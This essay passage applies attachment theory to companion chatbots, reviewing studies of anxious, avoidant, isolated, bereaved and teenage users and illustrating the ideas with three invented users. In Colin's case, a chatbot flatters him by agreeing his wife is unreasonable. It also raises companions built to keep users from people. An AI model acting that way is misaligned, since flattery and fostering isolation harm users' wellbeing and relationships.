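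The products were different too. Kai is a therapy chatbot that doesn't pose as a romantic partner. It leads users through exercises, includes prompts about their relationships outside the app, and passes worrying messages to clinicians. The trial shows that insecure people can benefit from a well-designed chatbot, but not that they would benefit from a typical companion. It also didn't measure whether the students turned more readily to other people, which matters most for Johnson's theory.

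### A crutch for avoidant users?

There is less evidence on avoidant users, and it is less consistent. In the ChatGPT study, users who were more avoidant trusted its information slightly less and reported smaller gains in self-efficacy, but were no more or less emotionally engaged with it. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites studies in which both anxious and avoidant people were more likely to engage emotionally with AI. In the Israeli trial, avoidant students used Kai more than others. Shoshani and colleagues suggest this may be because their participants were distressed and seeking help, and because Kai was anonymous.

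Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven American students for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*. All seven were in romantic relationships and used ChatGPT regularly. Three described themselves as secure, three as avoidant and one as a mixture. A secure student said that AI was a tool for organizing thoughts and that talking to it wouldn't replace talking to a girlfriend. Another student admitted, "I might use the AI as a crutch" to avoid being vulnerable to another person.

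These answers fit the theory closely, but the order of the questions may have influenced them. The interviewers explained the attachment styles and asked the students to choose one before asking about AI, so a student who had just called himself avoidant might have looked for avoidant things to say. None of the students considered themselves anxious, so the study provides no evidence on the harder question of whether reassurance makes anxiety worse.

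The crutch is still a useful comparison because its value depends on the injury. Someone with a broken ankle can use a crutch while the bone heals, but if she still uses it a year after the bone has healed, her leg will get weaker. Similarly, an avoidant man might tell a chatbot about his father's illness because he can't yet talk to his wife about it. To judge whether his reliance was healthy, we would want to know whether he had told her within a few months.

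### People with no safe other at hand

Some people have nobody to ring, and their realistic alternative to a chatbot is often the television or lying awake. A chatbot can be a better source of comfort than either, even if it is much worse than someone like Helen's sister, the comparison that most arguments against companion chatbots make.

We shouldn't assume that most users are in this position. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China recruited through online communities for companion users. Only 12% said they didn't see family or friends in person in a typical week, while 21% saw them every day or almost every day, though people can see their family daily and never tell them anything important. As in the other Chinese survey, people who saw the AI as more humanlike reported more problematic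 dependence.

An isolated person is likely to find a chatbot comforting, and the Israeli trial supports this. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot would also serve as a secure base. The unpleasantness of loneliness may be useful partly because it pushes people towards each other, as hunger pushes them towards food. A chatbot that eases loneliness could give a shy man the calm he needs to go to a chess club, or it could just make another evening at home tolerable. The second outcome does much less harm if he is housebound and there is no chess club.

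The most striking claim of benefit comes from a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for over a month. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 of the students (3%) said, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Unprompted answers are more convincing than a ticked box, and other students may have had similar experiences without mentioning them.

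But we can't conclude that Replika prevents suicide in 3% of its users. The study had no comparison group, and the 30 students were judging what they would otherwise have done. Anyone Replika had failed badly was less likely to still be using it or to answer a long survey about it. The data also date from late 2021, when Replika had scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. Those safeguards may explain some of the reported benefit, and other companions may not have them.

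The 30 students were also no lonelier than the others, so the figure isn't specifically about isolated people. They were more likely to report depression (23% compared with 6%) and to see Replika as humanlike. Seeing AI as humanlike was associated with problematic use in the Chinese surveys, but with the greatest reported benefit here. Perhaps seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes it matter more to someone, whether it helps or harms them.

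The evidence on bereaved people is very limited. A widow who talks to an ordinary chatbot about her husband at three in the morning is using it much as Helen does. Some companies instead offer a chatbot built from a dead person's photographs, videos and voice notes. The Australian Psychological Society's *The rise of AI-human intimacy in therapy* mentions these services, which charge about $14 for 100 messages, as a financial risk to grieving people.

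A simulated husband might also harm a widow psychologically by keeping her searching for someone she can't find, much as some users keep trying to bring back a lost chatbot. But people can draw security from remembering a loved one, and she might treat the simulation as a talking photograph. Researchers would have to follow bereaved users for a year or two to find out which response is more common.

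People abused by an attachment figure have a particular reason to prefer a chatbot. Someone who learned as a child that the person who comforts you may also hit you can reasonably want a listener that is physically unable to hurt them.

Some trauma therapists now use AI with such clients. EMDR Association UK's *Potential uses of AI in EMDR practice* (2026) describes how a therapist and client can use generative AI to create a compassionate attachment figure together. (EMDR, or eye movement desensitization and reprocessing, is a treatment for trauma.) Therapists already ask clients to imagine such a figure, but the AI version can reply. The association says that a figure the therapist and client develop carefully can become a "reparative presence" as well as a way of calming down.

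An imagined protector will never say anything the client doesn't expect, whereas a chatbot might say something unexpectedly helpful or something that frightens a traumatized client. A therapist in the room can help if the client is frightened. In the Israeli trial, symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell about equally whether students used Kai, attended group therapy or waited. This is a reason not to assume that a sympathetic chatbot heals trauma, though it isn't a test of the EMDR approach, because Kai wasn't designed to treat trauma and the symptoms were mostly mild. A trial could compare an AI figure with an imagined one and check afterwards whether clients found it easier to trust a person.

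### Teenagers

Adolescents should be considered separately because they are still moving their attachments from parents to friends and partners, one function at a time. A 15-year-old may already spend most of her time with friends but only be starting to go to them when she is upset. If a chatbot takes that role first, she could miss practice that an adult has already had, including practice at comforting a friend in return.

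A third of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had discussed something serious with an AI companion instead of a person. That may be sensible for a boy who wants to know whether a rash is normal. It is more worrying if he always chooses the companion over a person when he is frightened.

We can learn more about the worrying cases from teenagers themselves. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by users who appeared to be aged 13 to 17. The main reason these users gave for using it was emotional support, though some had started for stories or out of boredom. Several had created characters to stand in for missing or harmful parents. One described a bot as a father figure, and another asked whether it was healthy to rely on bots for the guidance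 parents normally give.

In 13% of the posts, a teenager put the app above everything else, and in 8% they described losing relationships or becoming more isolated. One had spent 89 hours on it in a week. These percentages don't measure how common such problems are, because the researchers searched for posts with words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach". We can learn from the posts what these problems are like, but not how many teenagers use the app without them.

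Some teenagers in the posts described giving up the bot or cutting down when they recognized the harm, when life offline picked up again, or when changes to the platform frustrated them. The second reason fits Johnson's theory best, because it suggests some needed the bot less once they had people to turn to. Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chat probably helped some teenagers who couldn't stop. But the decision also deprived a boy of the bot that was his only father figure, without giving him a better one.

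For a teenager, the secure base question should include whether she is learning to rely on people. A girl who writes stories with a chatbot for two hours a night and cries on her best friend's shoulder is probably doing fine. If a girl cries only to the chatbot, an adult should find out why and consider that the reason may be at home.

### Three invented users

The following cases illustrate how the six questions might work together. They are not a clinical instrument, and nobody has tested whether answers to the questions predict how people fare.

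Ines, 29, has just moved to a new city. She has high attachment anxiety and used to text her sister twenty times a day when she was worried. Colin, 44, is married, has a brother nearby and dislikes talking about his feelings. Margaret, 76, lost her husband in January and began using a companion chatbot in March, while recovering from a hip operation. The table compares their first and third months with a chatbot.

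| | Ines | Colin | Margaret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use a week | 8, then 8 | 3, then 5 | 10, then 10 |
| People they talk to properly in a week | 2, then 5 | 4, then 2 | 3, then 2 |
| Comfort | She calms down and sleeps | He calms down, but the same grievance is back by morning | She feels less alone in the evenings |
| Secure base | She has joined a choir and applied for a better job | He has stopped raising problems with his wife and turned down a training course | She has started going to the shops alone |
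| Accessibility | It is there every night, and she rings a friend if it is down | It is there every night, and he would tell nobody else | It is there every night, and her daughter rings on Sundays |
| Responsiveness | It asks what she is afraid of and whether she has told anyone | It agrees that his wife is unreasonable | It listens to stories about her husband and seldom asks about anyone living |
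| Engagement | Probably none, and she doesn't believe otherwise | Probably none, but he thinks it is fond of him | Probably none, and she prefers not to think about it |
| Mutuality | None with the app, but she helps a colleague through a divorce | None with the app, and he no longer asks how his brother is | None with the app, but she knits for her grandson |

Ines's reliance looks effective. She uses the app as much as ever, but she is bolder and has more people in her life. She might have made friends anyway, as people who move to a new city usually do, so we can't credit the app with all of this. But at least her reliance on it isn't getting in the way.

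Colin's reliance looks ineffective, although he uses the app least. The app comforts him but doesn't help him deal with what upset him, and his life is getting smaller. He might do better with a chatbot that asked about his wife's side of the story. If she were cruel to him, however, telling her less might be self-protection, and the fault would lie more with the marriage than with the app.

We can't tell from this evidence whether Margaret's reliance on the chatbot is healthy. She has become bolder, but her hip has healed and the worst of her grief may have passed, and either could explain the change. She talks to fewer people, but only because a neighbour moved away. It would help to know whether she has turned down any invitations since March, and whether she would tell her daughter if she had a fall. Seeing how she is in another three months would also help. It would be cruel to cut off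 the app just to see what happened.

Ranking these people by hours of use would have wrongly put Margaret at the greatest risk and Colin at the least. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes more generally that people who use a chatbot a similar amount can be doing so for casual enjoyment, for some extra reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

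Asking about engagement and mutuality with the app also doesn't distinguish the three users, because the app probably offers neither to any of them. The users differ in whether they matter to anyone else and have anyone to look after, so these questions are more useful when we ask them about a person's whole life.

### AI companions in therapy

The psychotherapist Esther Perel begins with much the same questions. On her podcast, she recently held what the Australian Psychological Society describes as her first couples session with a person and an AI companion, a young man and Astrid. Perel noticed that his manner changed markedly when Astrid spoke, as if he were drifting into a "love bubble".

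In a later interview, Perel said she would start by asking clients whether they have friends, whether they leave the house, and whether there are people "who would not be the same without you in their life", rather than by advising them for or against such a relationship. She also asked whether Astrid would help the young man have relationships with people, or whether its makers had built it to keep him away from them.

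Raquel Peel, a psychological researcher who listened to the episode, thought the client could practise communicating when little was at stake, and a therapist could watch his fears play out in the session instead of just hearing about them. She would worry if a client stopped leaving home or seeing friends and family. The recorded session shows that a therapist can learn something from including a companion in therapy, but one session can't show whether including it helps.

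Therapists can learn about the companion without inviting it into a session. Perel advised a therapist she was supervising to ask what the AI had said, what the client thought of it and whether it had helped. She warned that dismissing the AI is like pretending that clients never consult anyone else. Her advice seems wise, partly because a client who expects disapproval will probably stop mentioning the app.

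Bringing a companion into a therapy session also raises practical problems. Australian guidelines generally advise psychologists against letting clients record sessions, and the Australian Psychological Society notes that this advice could cover an AI companion. The client may be happy for a company to have a record of the session, but in couples therapy his wife would need to agree too.

There doesn't seem to be any detailed guidance from practitioners of emotionally focused therapy on clients' AI companions. A blog post from a therapy practice, *(AI Series Part 1) AI Therapy*, cites Bowlby and emotionally focused therapy to argue that AI therapy lacks real human connection, and compares getting support from AI to hugging a robot. But the post is an opinion about AI as a therapist, and doesn't cover what a couples therapist should do when a husband has been confiding in an app.

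We can make a reasonable guess from how the therapy treats other retreats. George's 12-step groups were much better for him than gambling, but he could use either to get away from Dianne. A therapist might see Tom's chatbot the same way. Priya doesn't look up, so Tom goes upstairs to his phone. She sees him on his phone again and decides he isn't interested in her, which makes her less likely to look up next time.

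The therapist could begin by asking Tom what he typed on the night he missed the promotion, without first asking him to delete the app. She could then help him say it to Priya, which he may find easier because he has already put it into words. But Priya may be hurt that he told the chatbot first, and the therapist would have to help Tom respond to that too.
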